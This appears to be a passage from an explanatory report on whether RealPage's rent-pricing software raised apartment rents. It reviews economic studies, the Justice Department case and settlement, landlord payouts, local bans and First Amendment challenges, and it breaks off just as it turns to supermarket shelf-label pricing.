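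Calder-Wang and Kim reply that the merger changed the ownership of LRO but not how it worked. RealPage says that neither program can access the other's database. The Justice Department agrees that LRO works differently, and says that the two groups of customers had separate user meetings. LRO had about 1.5 million apartments both at the time of the purchase and in 2023, so its customers don't seem to have moved to RealPage's own programs.

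If the programs stayed separate, the merger couldn't test whether landlords on the same program coordinate. It does make less plausible the critics' argument that sharing a vendor is enough to soften competition, whatever software the vendor supplies. The strongest evidence for coordination therefore still comes from the neighbourhood comparison and the demand model, without support from an event that changed which landlords used which program. RealPage planned to retire both YieldStar and LRO by the end of 2024, which would move their customers to AI Revenue Management or to other suppliers. That would be a better test than the merger, although lawsuits and local bans affected landlords' behaviour at about the same time.

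In 2025, Majidzadeh and colleagues also compared rents directly, pairing 5,089 buildings run by companies named in the lawsuits with others of similar size, age and occupancy in the same metropolitan area. The first group charged $0.23 more per square foot each month. For a 900-square-foot apartment, that is $207 a month, which is too much for the software alone to explain. The highest gain RealPage advertised was 7 percent, which would come to $207 only if the rent was nearly $3,000. The pairing didn't account for differences between neighbourhoods of the same city, and matching on occupancy is a mistake if the software changes occupancy. When the researchers used a neural network to predict rents for 50 simulated properties with and without RealPage, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.45).

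### Nearly full buildings

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues, two of whom have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, say the best published estimate is the rent increase of about 1.5 percent in the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. They argue that apartment markets make larger effects unlikely, mainly because landlords gain little by coordinating when nearby buildings are almost full. A tenant who leaves because of the rent then can't move next door, so the buildings barely compete. Average occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026.

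The argument raises a problem for Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test. Their model makes an additional tenant cost the landlord more as the building fills up, but it assumes that tenants who leave can move into any other building. If the other buildings nearby are in fact full, a landlord can charge a high rent without coordinating with anyone, and the test might wrongly indicate coordination.

But a building needs few empty apartments to take in the tenants who leave a neighbour over a small rent difference. The average building in the data has 194 apartments, so at 94.3 percent occupancy about 11 are empty. If a neighbour of the same size raises its rent by one percent, the model predicts that it will lose about six tenants, of whom only one or two will look for another large building. Some of the 11 apartments will be between tenants or under repair, but there should usually be room for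 one or two more people. The argument about lack of space is stronger for cities with severe shortages, or for a landlord who wants to raise rents by 10 percent.

Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts lead to lower rents. A landlord who doesn't know how many renters will come next month has a reason to hold apartments back in case someone offers more, and a reliable forecast weakens that reason. Ezrielev also expects the software to fill buildings, because correcting a rent that is too high attracts many tenants, while correcting one that is too low loses few. Like RealPage, he points out that national occupancy rose as the software spread, but building-level data show that during the recovery, adopters' buildings were emptier than similar ones, and emptiest where the software was most widely used.

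Ezrielev also criticizes the model for treating each year separately, which ignores the value of waiting for a better-paying tenant. Calder-Wang and Kim answer that this matters less for apartments than for airline seats, because a lease lasts a year or more and an empty week costs a small part of the lease's value. They also say that, unlike business travellers, renters who pay more don't systematically come to the market later. But they have only one observation a year, so they can't tell whether adopters hold apartments back for better-paying tenants.

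### Sharing information without colluding

Landlords who use the software may not be coordinating, even if their rents are too high for ordinary competition. A program that gives every landlord more information about demand changes what each would charge independently, and the conduct test doesn't allow for this. In a preliminary paper from January 2026, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues examine this possibility using the same rental data and the demand estimates from 2024. Without assuming what landlords know, they work out which marginal costs would be compatible with the observed rents under any possible pattern of shared information. If no plausible cost fits, landlords must be keeping rents up in some other way, such as by punishing anyone who undercuts.

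Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithm, and they told the February conference that their findings are not forensic evidence of collusion. They suggest one reason a vendor might still recommend coordinated rents, which Harrington argues would drive customers away. Coordinated rents rise as more landlords join, so the vendor could point to growing gains when a landlord considers leaving. Calder-Wang and Kim also propose that authorities use tests like theirs to decide when to demand access to a vendor's code.

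The landlords in the study used a different product under different rules from those who use RealPage's software today. The study's data end in 2019, before the pandemic and the surge in rents that followed, and before RealPage released AI Revenue Management, YieldStar's similar successor. Under the November 2025 settlement, RealPage must also stop using competitors' private data when the program runs.

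## What the rent-software lawsuits and bans have established

Calder-Wang and Kim had to work out what rent software does from rents and occupancy alone. Government lawyers could demand RealPage's documents and question its clients under oath, and they have published much of what they obtained, but courts have tested very little of it. A complaint contains only allegations, even when it quotes a real email, because the lawyers choose which emails to quote and the other side hasn't responded yet. An admission comes from the company itself, and a finding comes from a judge or jury who has heard both sides. The settlements in these cases contain no findings about whether the software raised rents.

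### How the software used rivals' data

RealPage doesn't dispute that its software used private data from competing landlords. It told ProPublica in 2022 that its pricing program used clients' internal rents in aggregated and anonymous form, and that this was legal. Former employees said that a manager couldn't look up an individual rival's private data.

Most of the detail comes from the Justice Department's amended complaint of January 2025 in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The department alleges that RealPage collected the length of each lease, the rent after discounts, and the number of visitors and applicants, and updated these records every night. About 3 million apartments were in buildings that used YieldStar or AIRM, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million because landlords who bought only its property management or analytics programs also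 agreed to share their data. A landlord who set rents by hand could therefore still supply data used to recommend a competitor's rents.

According to the department, RealPage trained AIRM's models on millions of leases and retrained them three or four times a year. Every night the program recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building) based on a comparison with similar buildings nearby. It then priced each individual apartment, and if the landlord had switched on a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the price depended partly on when competitors' leases would expire. This last step ran even when the manager had rejected the recommended rent, so rivals' data could still affect the price.

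A revenue director at Greystar testified that she understood her company's data was pooled with data from competing landlords. Her testimony is stronger evidence than the lawyers' summary, but it concerns an agreement to share data, not an agreement on rents.

The complaint also bears on which elasticity the program uses, because the department describes a curve that estimates how many leases one property would gain or lose at each rent. If the description is accurate, RealPage was trying to estimate demand for a single building, as a competing landlord would. But the department doesn't explain how RealPage separated the effect of a building's own rent from the effect of its neighbours' rents. If those rents moved together, the estimate could still be too low, as in the two-building example, where the vendor measured nine lost tenants instead of ten.

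Some features treated rent increases and decreases differently. The program calculated a minimum and a maximum rent from the comparison group, and it could recommend more than the maximum but never less than the minimum. When too many leases were due to end in the same month, it raised the price of leases ending then, but it never cut the price of leases ending in months when few were due to end.

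If every building in a group followed the software's recommendations exactly, none could undercut the group's lowest rent, and that minimum could hardly fall however weak demand became. That would seriously weaken the view that the software only follows demand. In practice, managers could override the program, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters charged less than other landlords in 2009, so if such a floor existed then, it can't have been that rigid.

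When a building had too few leases, RealPage borrowed records from a similar one. One of the country's largest landlords relied on borrowed records at more than 80 percent of its properties. The Justice Department argues that neighbouring buildings that borrow from the same sources will get similar recommendations. This is plausible, but rents can be similar without being high.

### Accepting and refusing recommendations

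The department alleges that RealPage made its recommendations easier to accept than to refuse. Managers could accept many at once but had to refuse each one separately and give a written reason. RealPage wanted reasons based on information the model lacked, such as nearby construction, and didn't accept a mere preference for another price. The reason usually went to a RealPage pricing advisor, who could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept. At least 683 ZIP codes had an advisor who was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords.

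Landlords could also let the program accept its own recommendations. By default, it could accept changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, so the rent for a $2,000 apartment could go up by $160 in a week without anyone approving it. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off. RealPage's internal training described the goal as getting clients to trust the program enough to accept every recommendation. If a client was reluctant, advisors tried to get the feature switched on with a limit of zero, so that it accepted no changes. Later, they would only have to persuade the client to raise the limit.

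Automatic acceptance may partly explain why reported acceptance rates range from under half to 90 percent. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, told ProPublica that building staff typically objected to 10 to 20 percent of recommendations. But if the program recommends an 8 percent increase and the automatic limit is 3 percent, the rent can rise 3 percent without any objection. RealPage counts this as a refusal because the final rent isn't within 1 percent of the recommendation. And it counts a recommendation as accepted even if the manager would have charged that rent anyway. Acceptance rates therefore cannot measure how much the software changed rents.

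### What the executives said

Dozens of tenants sued RealPage after ProPublica published an investigation of its rent-setting software in October 2022. The investigation described a conference the summer before, where a RealPage vice president, Jay Parsons, said that apartment rents had recently risen by as much as 14.5 percent and asked a colleague, Andrew Bowen, what role the software had played. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," Bowen answered.

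Bowen was promoting the product and gave no comparison with landlords who didn't use it. Rents were rising across the country that year, and the 2 to 3 percent gap that Calder-Wang and Kim measured before the pandemic is far too small to explain a 14.5 percent increase.

Jeffrey Roper's remark about landlords who charge too little is closer to what the lawsuits allege. He told ProPublica, "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system." A landlord who thinks this way will be glad when competitors buy the software, but the remark doesn't show that anyone wrote it to stop landlords from undercutting each other.

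Other stories in the same article suggest that rents can go up without coordination. Camden, a large apartment owner, tested an early version of YieldStar on townhouses in Houston beside a construction site. The leasing staff wanted to offer a discount, but the program suggested a higher rent, and the townhouses let for significantly more than the staff expected. Because this was a prototype, neighbouring landlords can't have been following it too. In 2006, after Camden adopted YieldStar, its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points and its revenue by 7.4 percent. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. He later told ProPublica that this sounded awful and didn't reflect his views.

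ProPublica reported in 2025 that prosecutors had cited a landlord who told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within eleven months. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Neither statement shows much about the software's effect on rents without data on what similar buildings charged over the same period.

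The complaint's most damaging passages describe direct contact between competing landlords and have little to do with the program. In September 2020, according to the department, a director at Camden emailed LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment company Blackstone, to ask how much it was raising rents on renewed leases. The two exchanged figures, and Camden then raised its own cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. If this is true, a ban on software wouldn't have stopped the two companies from influencing each other's rents.

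### The federal settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, added six landlords to the case in January 2025 and settled with RealPage in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement terms, and the table compares them with the department's allegations.

| | Alleged practice | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data for daily recommendations | Rivals' private leases, applications and future vacancies | The owner's own private data and public data, with two exceptions |
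| Data for training the models | Private data, refreshed three or four times a year | Private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local effects in the models | – | State level at most for the three existing models, national level only for new ones |
| Limits on recommended rents | Never below the group's minimum, sometimes above its maximum | The same percentage in both directions, which the landlord chooses |
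| Automatic acceptance | Defaults of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Refusing a recommendation | Written reasons, with disputes going to the manager's boss | RealPage may not impede refusals or reward acceptance |

One exception covers buildings with less than two years of records. If their owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing owners in one area. The other allows limited use of market surveys that RealPage carried out before September 30, 2024, but RealPage may not conduct new ones.

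The training rules are stricter than the 12-month limit alone. RealPage can treat a lease record as inactive once it is 16 months old, because few American leases last longer than a year. It can train only one model on rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and the department may inspect the code. None of the terms listed in the department's announcement requires RealPage to pay anything.

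These rules make it much harder for one landlord's current rents to affect a rival's recommendations, and they remove the bias against rent cuts. But RealPage can still supply competing landlords with the same program, and that program could coordinate their rents even without private data. In its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules". The answer depends largely on what the monitor finds in the code.

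A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). Judges in such cases decide only whether a deal falls within the range of the public interest, not whether the allegations are true. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that RealPage consented without a trial or admitting anything. Renters can't use the judgment in their own lawsuits as evidence that RealPage broke the law.

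### Payments by landlords

The Justice Department has also settled with five landlords, first Cortland in January 2025 and then Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle. Pinnacle's terms, described in the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), are in one respect stricter than RealPage's. Pinnacle may not use another company's program trained on other landlords' data, however old. It also may not use one that pools data from buildings Pinnacle manages for different owners, since a single manager can coordinate the rents of competing owners without an outside vendor.

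Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. It manages over 820,000 rental units, so the payment is less than $9 per unit. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

The largest sum comes from the renters' class action in Tennessee. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 and about forty contributing landlords and managers. RealPage is not among them. Anyone who paid rent in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 can file a claim until January 29, 2027. The court approved the settlements in October 2026, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing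 case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The landlords deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court hasn't decided who is right.

Innocent companies can have good reasons to settle. Suppose a landlord is sure that it overcharged nobody but sees a one-in-ten chance that a jury will find $50 million in damages. American antitrust law triples damages, so the landlord's expected loss is $15 million. If the trial would cost another $10 million, settling for anything below $25 million saves the landlord money on average. A landlord that did raise rents illegally might pay the same amount if the renters' evidence was weak.

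The size of the fund also does not measure how much renters lost. Divided among the 4.2 million apartments that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate were priced with the software, it comes to about $86 each before lawyers' fees, or roughly a dollar a month over the seven years. If the researchers' estimate of $25 a month is right, renters lost about 25 times as much as the fund contains, but if RealPage is right, they lost nothing.

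### Cases that could still produce findings

A verdict against the landlords might not mean that rents rose, because American courts treat an outright agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself ("per se"), whatever its effect on prices. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits.

Judges have disagreed about which legal standard applies to rent software. In December 2024 Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Washington State, refused to dismiss a case against Yardi and its clients, and held that the renters had plausibly alleged a per se violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024). The Tennessee court had let the RealPage case proceed in 2023, but under the rule of reason. Neither ruling established any facts, because judges assume the allegations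 are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

In *Algorithm Price-Fixing Ruling May Lower Antitrust Claims Bar*, the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts these cases with lawsuits over hotel software. Courts found no basis for inferring an agreement between the hotels because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software pooled private data. This is why plaintiffs in the rent lawsuits emphasize private data so much.

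Several states are still suing RealPage and have told the court in North Carolina that the federal settlement doesn't end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has cancelled the March 29, 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial against RealPage and several landlords (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### What the new laws forbid

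San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, and Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists thirteen other cities and counties that have passed one. New York was the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The laws differ mainly in whether they restrict only private data or also shared programs that run on public data.

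| Place | In force from | What the law forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Programs that use competitors' non-public data to advise on rent or occupancy | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month |
| Providence | May 2025 | Rent-setting algorithms | Up to $500 per day |
| Hoboken | July 2025 | Software, algorithms or data-sharing platforms that coordinate or recommend rents | – |
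| Seattle | July 2025 | Specified "coordinating services" | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| New York State | December 2025 | Software recommendations that pool landlords' data, public or private | – |
| California | January 2026 | Shared pricing algorithms used in an illegal agreement or through coercion | – |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Programs that use competitors' non-public data to advise on rent or vacancy | – |

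San Diego's law resembles San Francisco's. A landlord in either city could use a shared program that runs on advertised rents. New York's law is broader because it bars pooling landlords' data of any type for pricing, according to *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* in the property newsletter CRE Daily. The law covers advice on lease renewals and occupancy as well as on rents.

California's Assembly Bill 325 applies to every industry, including groceries, whether or not the data is private. It doesn't ban shared algorithms outright, but a company breaks the law if it uses one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if it coerces others into adopting the recommended price. A landlord who freely follows a shared program, without any agreement with others, may be within the law in California but not in New York.

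A rule about private data can leave out programs like LRO, which relied mostly on information landlords entered about their competitors and showed the strongest pattern in the neighbourhood comparison. A ban on shared programs covers them, but it may deprive smaller landlords of forecasts they can't produce themselves, while the largest companies can write their own software.

### Free speech and the first enforcement cases

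Two days after announcing its federal settlement, RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, to block the state's law. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), RealPage argued that a recommended rent is lawful advice and that punishing it violates the First Amendment. James replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

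By the end of September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan had blocked enforcement of part of New York's rent software law while the case continues. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law regulates protected speech. In October, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked the judge to withdraw the order, and RealPage opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

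The First Amendment doesn't protect price-fixing agreements, even though they consist of words. RealPage's First Amendment argument is strongest where a law covers advice based on public information, without any agreement between landlords. The laws that best fit the economic theory of coordination may therefore be the hardest to defend in court. RealPage also sued Berkeley, California, over its ordinance, but permanently dropped the case in January 2026, the month the ordinance took effect.

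The federal government could challenge these laws too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. If the department sued over a rule on private rent data, it would be challenging limits similar to those in its own settlements.

In July and August 2026, tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia sued landlords under the local laws. The defendants include Greystar, UDR, Essex and Willow Bridge. Providence has taken Audubon Capital Partners to municipal court over rents in one building. Landlords can respond that they had already switched off the prohibited functions, since RealPage and others changed their products around the time the laws took effect. Morgan Lewis expects the date of the change in each building to be critical.

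These laws can impose penalties far larger than the extra rent tenants paid. A San Francisco landlord with 194 apartments, the average building size in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, could face up to $2.3 million for a year's use of a prohibited program. If the program raised rent by $25 a month per apartment, the extra rent for the year would be about $58,000. Philadelphia lets tenants choose between three times their actual losses and a flat $2,000 per violation, so they can win without showing that they overpaid. A court may therefore rule for tenants because the landlord used a forbidden program, without deciding whether it raised the rent.

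## How much the software adds to rents

No court has calculated what renters lost, so the figures come from economists, campaigners and RealPage's own advertising. They range from about 1.4 to 13 percent of the rent. Some measure only the effect of coordination, while others measure the software's whole effect.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination among customers of the same program added an average of $24.90 a month to adopters' rents in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the $1,798 average rent they report for that year. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of coordination in 2023 at $70 a month, or 4 percent. The 1.5 percent figure that Doane and colleagues cite comes from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so it isn't a separate estimate.

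The table converts the estimates into yearly costs. Its last column divides each total by the number of American households that rent, which is 44 million according to the Fortune article *Here's how much landlords' software is to blame for your high rents* (Botros, 2024). RealPage advertises that AI Revenue Management will outperform the market by up to 7 percent, and the last row gives an upper limit by counting all of that as higher rent.

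| Extra rent per month in an adopter's building | Share of rent | Cost to that tenant per year | Cost to all renters per year | Average renting household, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25, if customers of the same program coordinate | 1.4% | $299 | $1.26 billion | $2.40 |
| $53, if all RealPage's customers coordinate | 3.0% | $637 | $2.7 billion | $5.10 |
| $70, the White House figure | 4% | $840 | $3.8 billion | $7.20 |
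| $126, if RealPage's 7% were all rent | 7% | $1,510 | $6.3 billion | $12.00 |

Calder-Wang and Kim's paper mistakenly gives the yearly total for the first row as $1.5 billion. They correctly multiply $24.90 by 4.2 million apartments to get about $105 million a month, but twelve months of that is $1.26 billion. A total of $1.5 billion would require an effect of about $30 a month or about five million apartments.

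The extra $299 a year that a tenant pays in an adopter's building is about as much as the average household would lose if grocery prices rose by 4.6 percent. Doane and colleagues point out that 1.5 percent is far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels, but rent is most tenants' largest bill, so even a small percentage increase costs them a lot.

### $25 or $53

The $53 figure assumes that RealPage coordinated the rents of both programs' customers after it bought LRO in 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim led with that figure at the February 2026 conference, but their paper from the same month leads with $25. The paper better supports the lower figure. For 2018 and 2019, its conduct test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all RealPage's customers from competition, and rents didn't respond to the merger.

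The $25 is an average, and the estimated effect varies widely between places because coordination adds little where few neighbours use the same program. In 2019 the effect was under $9 in the lowest quarter of cases and over $36 in the highest.

The estimates also change oddly over time. The effect fell from $13.60 in 2009 to $11.90 in 2012, while the share of buildings using the software rose from 6.5 to 19.3 percent. The effect then nearly doubled to $22.60 in 2013, although adoption and average rents barely changed. The average rent in the same series fell by 24 percent between 2009 and 2011, far more than market rents did, so the mix of buildings probably changed. The growth of the effect since 2009 should therefore be read with caution.

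### How the White House reached $70

CEA (2024) explains the calculation in an appendix. It uses Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 elasticities, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all large buildings together. It assumes that a program's customers, acting together, face an elasticity between the two, which gets closer to −1.93 as their share of apartments grows. It uses this elasticity and Zillow's rent data to calculate landlords' cost per apartment, assuming current rents are coordinated. It then calculates what landlords with the same costs would charge if each priced alone.

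An example with a rent of $1,750 and a program used in 22 percent of apartments reproduces the national figure. The elasticity for the group is −4.79 + 0.22 × 2.86, or −4.16. At that elasticity, the markup would be 24 percent of the rent, which implies a cost of about $1,329. A landlord with the same cost and an elasticity of −4.79 would charge 1,329 / (1 − 1/4.79), or $1,680, which is $70 less.

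The result depends heavily on how many departing tenants the group keeps. Moving from −4.79 to −4.16 amounts to assuming that when a building raises its rent, 13 of every 100 tenants who leave go to another building on the same program. But in the 2026 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's model, only 21 of every 100 go to any large building, so a program with 22 percent of those buildings would keep about five. Using five instead of 13 in the example gives $22, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate.

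Their numbers aren't fully consistent either. The 2026 elasticities of −3.26 and −1.30 imply that about 60 of every 100 departing tenants would move to another large building, not 21. Using those elasticities in the White House method would raise the estimate in the example from $70 to $118. The figure of 21 is easier to reconcile with an average effect of only $25, so $70 is probably too high.

The neighbourhood comparison, which doesn't rely on the demand model, also points to a lower figure. It implies that if a fifth of the apartments in a neighbourhood use the same program, adopters' rents are 0.8 percent higher for YieldStar ($15 on a rent of $1,798) and 1.4 percent higher for LRO ($26). For the increase to reach the White House's 4 percent, nearly every apartment nearby would have to use YieldStar, or more than half would have to use LRO.

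RealPage senior vice president Jennifer Bowcock also objected to the estimate, telling the property news outlet Bisnow that the White House economists had no access to the company's data and wrongly assumed that all property managers set coordinated rents. The first complaint carries little weight, because the economists took their figures on how many apartments use the software from a report RealPage had published. They acknowledge assuming that all managers coordinate, and they relied on Calder-Wang and Kim's test to justify it. If the assumption is wrong, the cost of coordination is zero.

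Both teams call their estimates lower bounds because landlords without the software can also raise rents when their competitors do. If the other 40 million or so renting households each paid just $1 more a month, the yearly total would rise by almost $480 million. But "lower bound" is too strong, because other errors could make the estimates too high. Landlords may coordinate only partly, and the White House economists acknowledge that the software shouldn't be blamed for the cost if landlords would have coordinated without it.

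### Adding the effects of quick pricing

The $25 and $70 estimates leave out the effects of following demand faster, which can raise or lower the rent, so they don't measure the software's total effect on what a tenant pays.

Calder-Wang and Kim illustrate this with Seattle. In 2009, few landlords there used the software, so coordination added little to rents, and quick pricing lowered adopters' rents below what other landlords charged. By 2019, coordination added much more, and quick pricing also raised rents.

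Their comparison of adopters with similar landlords across 50 metropolitan areas includes both effects. A simple average of the yearly rent differences from 2008 to 2018 is about 0.7 percent, because adopters' lower rents in the recession offset much of their higher rents in the recovery. Weighting each year by the number of apartments adopters had doubles this to 1.4 percent, since most landlords adopted the software after the worst of the recession. The $25 estimate is also 1.4 percent of rent, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

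The weighted average is the best available estimate of how much more adopters' tenants paid over those eleven years, but it is imprecise. It leaves out any resulting rent increases by neighbouring landlords without the software, which would make the true effect larger. It also covers one recession and one long recovery, and a period with more downturns would give a lower figure.

RealPage advertises larger gains. An undated RealPage page offers to show landlords how YieldStar can help them outperform the market by 3 to 7 percent. Like the company's other claims, this one is about revenue, not rent alone, and doesn't show that the software caused the difference. Since RealPage has an incentive to advertise the largest number it can defend, 7 percent is a reasonable upper limit for the average landlord.

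Some critics give much higher estimates. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A New Culprit in the Housing Crisis* reports overcharges of 12 percent in Phoenix and 13 percent in Tucson. Individual neighbourhoods could exceed the average, but these figures cover tens of thousands of apartments and are almost twice what the seller of the software promises its customers.

### The software's share of rising rents

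Rents rose by as much as 33 percent during the pandemic, according to Botros, or about $593 a month on a rent of $1,798. If coordination had added all of its extra cost in those years, the estimate of $25 a month would account for 4 percent of the increase for an adopter's tenant, and the estimate of $70 would account for 12 percent. Averaged over all renting households, the two estimates would account for 0.4 and 1.2 percent.

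Most of the extra cost was probably added years ago. Software that raises rents by 1.4 percent does so once, and rents then grow at the same rate as before unless more landlords adopt it or it becomes more effective. Landlords who had adopted it had 25 percent of the apartments in Calder-Wang and Kim's data in 2011 and 34 percent in 2019. Nobody has measured whether AI Revenue Management, which came later, had a larger effect.

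Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project told Botros that RealPage and its clients were potentially responsible for about a quarter of rent inflation. In the scenario he considers most accurate, landlords using RealPage have 4.8 million apartments and charge 7 percent too much, which raises rents for all other apartments by 2 percent. Botros estimates that multifamily buildings contain about 14 million apartments, so the average overcharge would be 3.7 percent. That is about 11 percent of a 33 percent increase. It would be a quarter only if rents had risen by about 15 percent.

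Stoller also estimates that a tenant in a city affected by RealPage should pay $1,579 a month instead of $2,070, but that would be an overcharge of 31 percent, which is hard to reconcile with his figure of 7 percent. He acknowledged that he isn't an expert on rental data and that the true share could be higher or lower.

### Tests using public data

Majidzadeh and colleagues' student project found a rent gap too large for the software alone to have caused. Their study of the 2017 merger is more informative because it follows the same cities over time.

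The researchers first tried to compare six cities where the merged company had at least 35 percent of the market with eight where it had gained little. Rents in the first group had been growing more slowly even before the merger, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. They then used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other cities chosen so that its past rents closely match those of the city under study. If the city's rents rise faster than this average after the merger, the merger may be the reason.

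The study compared actual rents with predicted rents in three ways for each of Atlanta, Dallas, Denver, Phoenix, Tampa and Washington, D.C. Thirteen of the 18 estimates were negative, meaning that rents were lower than predicted. Phoenix was the only city with a significant increase in all three estimates, ranging from $56 to $104 a month. This may not support the claim about Phoenix overcharges, because RealPage had a larger share of the market in Atlanta and Dallas, where rents showed no consistent increase. Phoenix also had a growing population, which could raise rents faster than in the comparison cities.

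A 2026 preprint, *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration*, examines whether the software costs renters of colour more, using 665 census tracts in ten metropolitan areas. Between 2019 and 2023, rents grew 2.8 percentage points more in tracts where five large landlords owned twice as large a share of the apartments. Among tracts where these landlords owned many apartments, rents grew 5.9 points more in those where most residents were people of colour than in comparable white areas of the same city.

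The first result is uncertain. It is significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.030) if the calculation ignores similarities between tracts in the same metropolitan area, but not if it allows for them (p = 0.086). The rent data are also for ZIP codes, so several tracts can share one rent figure. The racial gap is significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.039).

The greater problem is that the preprint measures ownership rather than software use. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's list, all five companies adopted pricing software between 2006 and 2008, more than a decade before the rent growth in question. Something else about these companies or the places where they own buildings could explain why rents there rose faster after 2019. The preprint controls for vacancies and the share of income tenants already spent on rent, but not for the arrival of new residents or jobs. The racial gap deserves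 a study with records of which buildings used the software, because tenants who can't easily move elsewhere would be easier to overcharge.

### Rents after a ban

If the software raises rents, banning it should lower them. A Washington Examiner opinion article instead blames the bans for rent increases of 7.3 percent in New York and 16.9 percent in San Francisco, but those figures don't show whether the bans raised or lowered rents.

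The dates alone rule out the comparison for San Francisco. The article appeared in June 2026 and reports rent increases over the previous year, but the city's ban took effect in October 2024, so the whole period falls after the ban. New York State's law took effect in December 2025, about halfway through the period, so the increase there includes months when the software was still legal.

New AI jobs were also raising San Francisco's rents, according to CoStar News' *Two tech hubs, two trends* (2026), and so was a shortage of homes. The Real Deal's *San Francisco rents up, Los Angeles rents down in new report* (2026) reports that builders completed only 1,597 homes in San Francisco in 2024, the fewest in a decade, and that 3.3 percent of the city's apartments were vacant in January 2026. In Los Angeles, where builders completed 15,095 apartments in 2025, the vacancy rate was 6.1 percent.

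Smithberg (2026) reported in *Rents Are Rising, But Apartment Landlords Still Lack Pricing Power* that rents were also rising faster across the country by July 2026. Some of the increase in New York and San Francisco would therefore probably have happened without any ban.

A ban that worked could easily go unnoticed in such figures. Suppose San Francisco's ban had cut every rent in the city by 1.4 percent. Without it, rents would have risen by 18.6 percent instead of 16.9 percent, but nobody could tell that from the actual increase alone. The effect on the city's average rent would be even smaller, because most apartments never used the software. If a tenth of them did, removing a 1.4 percent overcharge would lower the average by 0.14 percent. For the same reason, falling rents after a ban wouldn't show that the ban had worked.

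As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled study of any of the bans or settlements. Such a study would have to compare buildings whose managers stopped using the software with similar buildings that never used it, both in the city with the ban and in others without one. A clean comparison may have been possible only briefly. San Francisco's ban came first, followed by Philadelphia's in February 2025 and San Diego's that June. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data in its daily recommendations everywhere, so landlords in the comparison cities were also due to lose the feature that most of the bans target.

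## Whether supermarkets raise prices when demand rises

It is easier to see how supermarkets use electronic shelf labels than how landlords use rent software. Supermarkets install the labels one store at a time, on dates the chain knows, and anybody can read the prices. Landlords adopted rent software over many years, often without announcing it, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to piece together a list of users.

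Critics worry most about surge pricing. In August 2024 the Democratic senators Warren and Casey asked Kroger why it was installing the labels, which they feared would help large grocers "squeeze consumers to increase profits". Newsday reports that Cesar Aguilar, an Arizona state representative who proposed banning the labels, pointed out that grocers study when people shop the most. He feared that they would raise and lower prices from day to day.

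### Surges at one American chain

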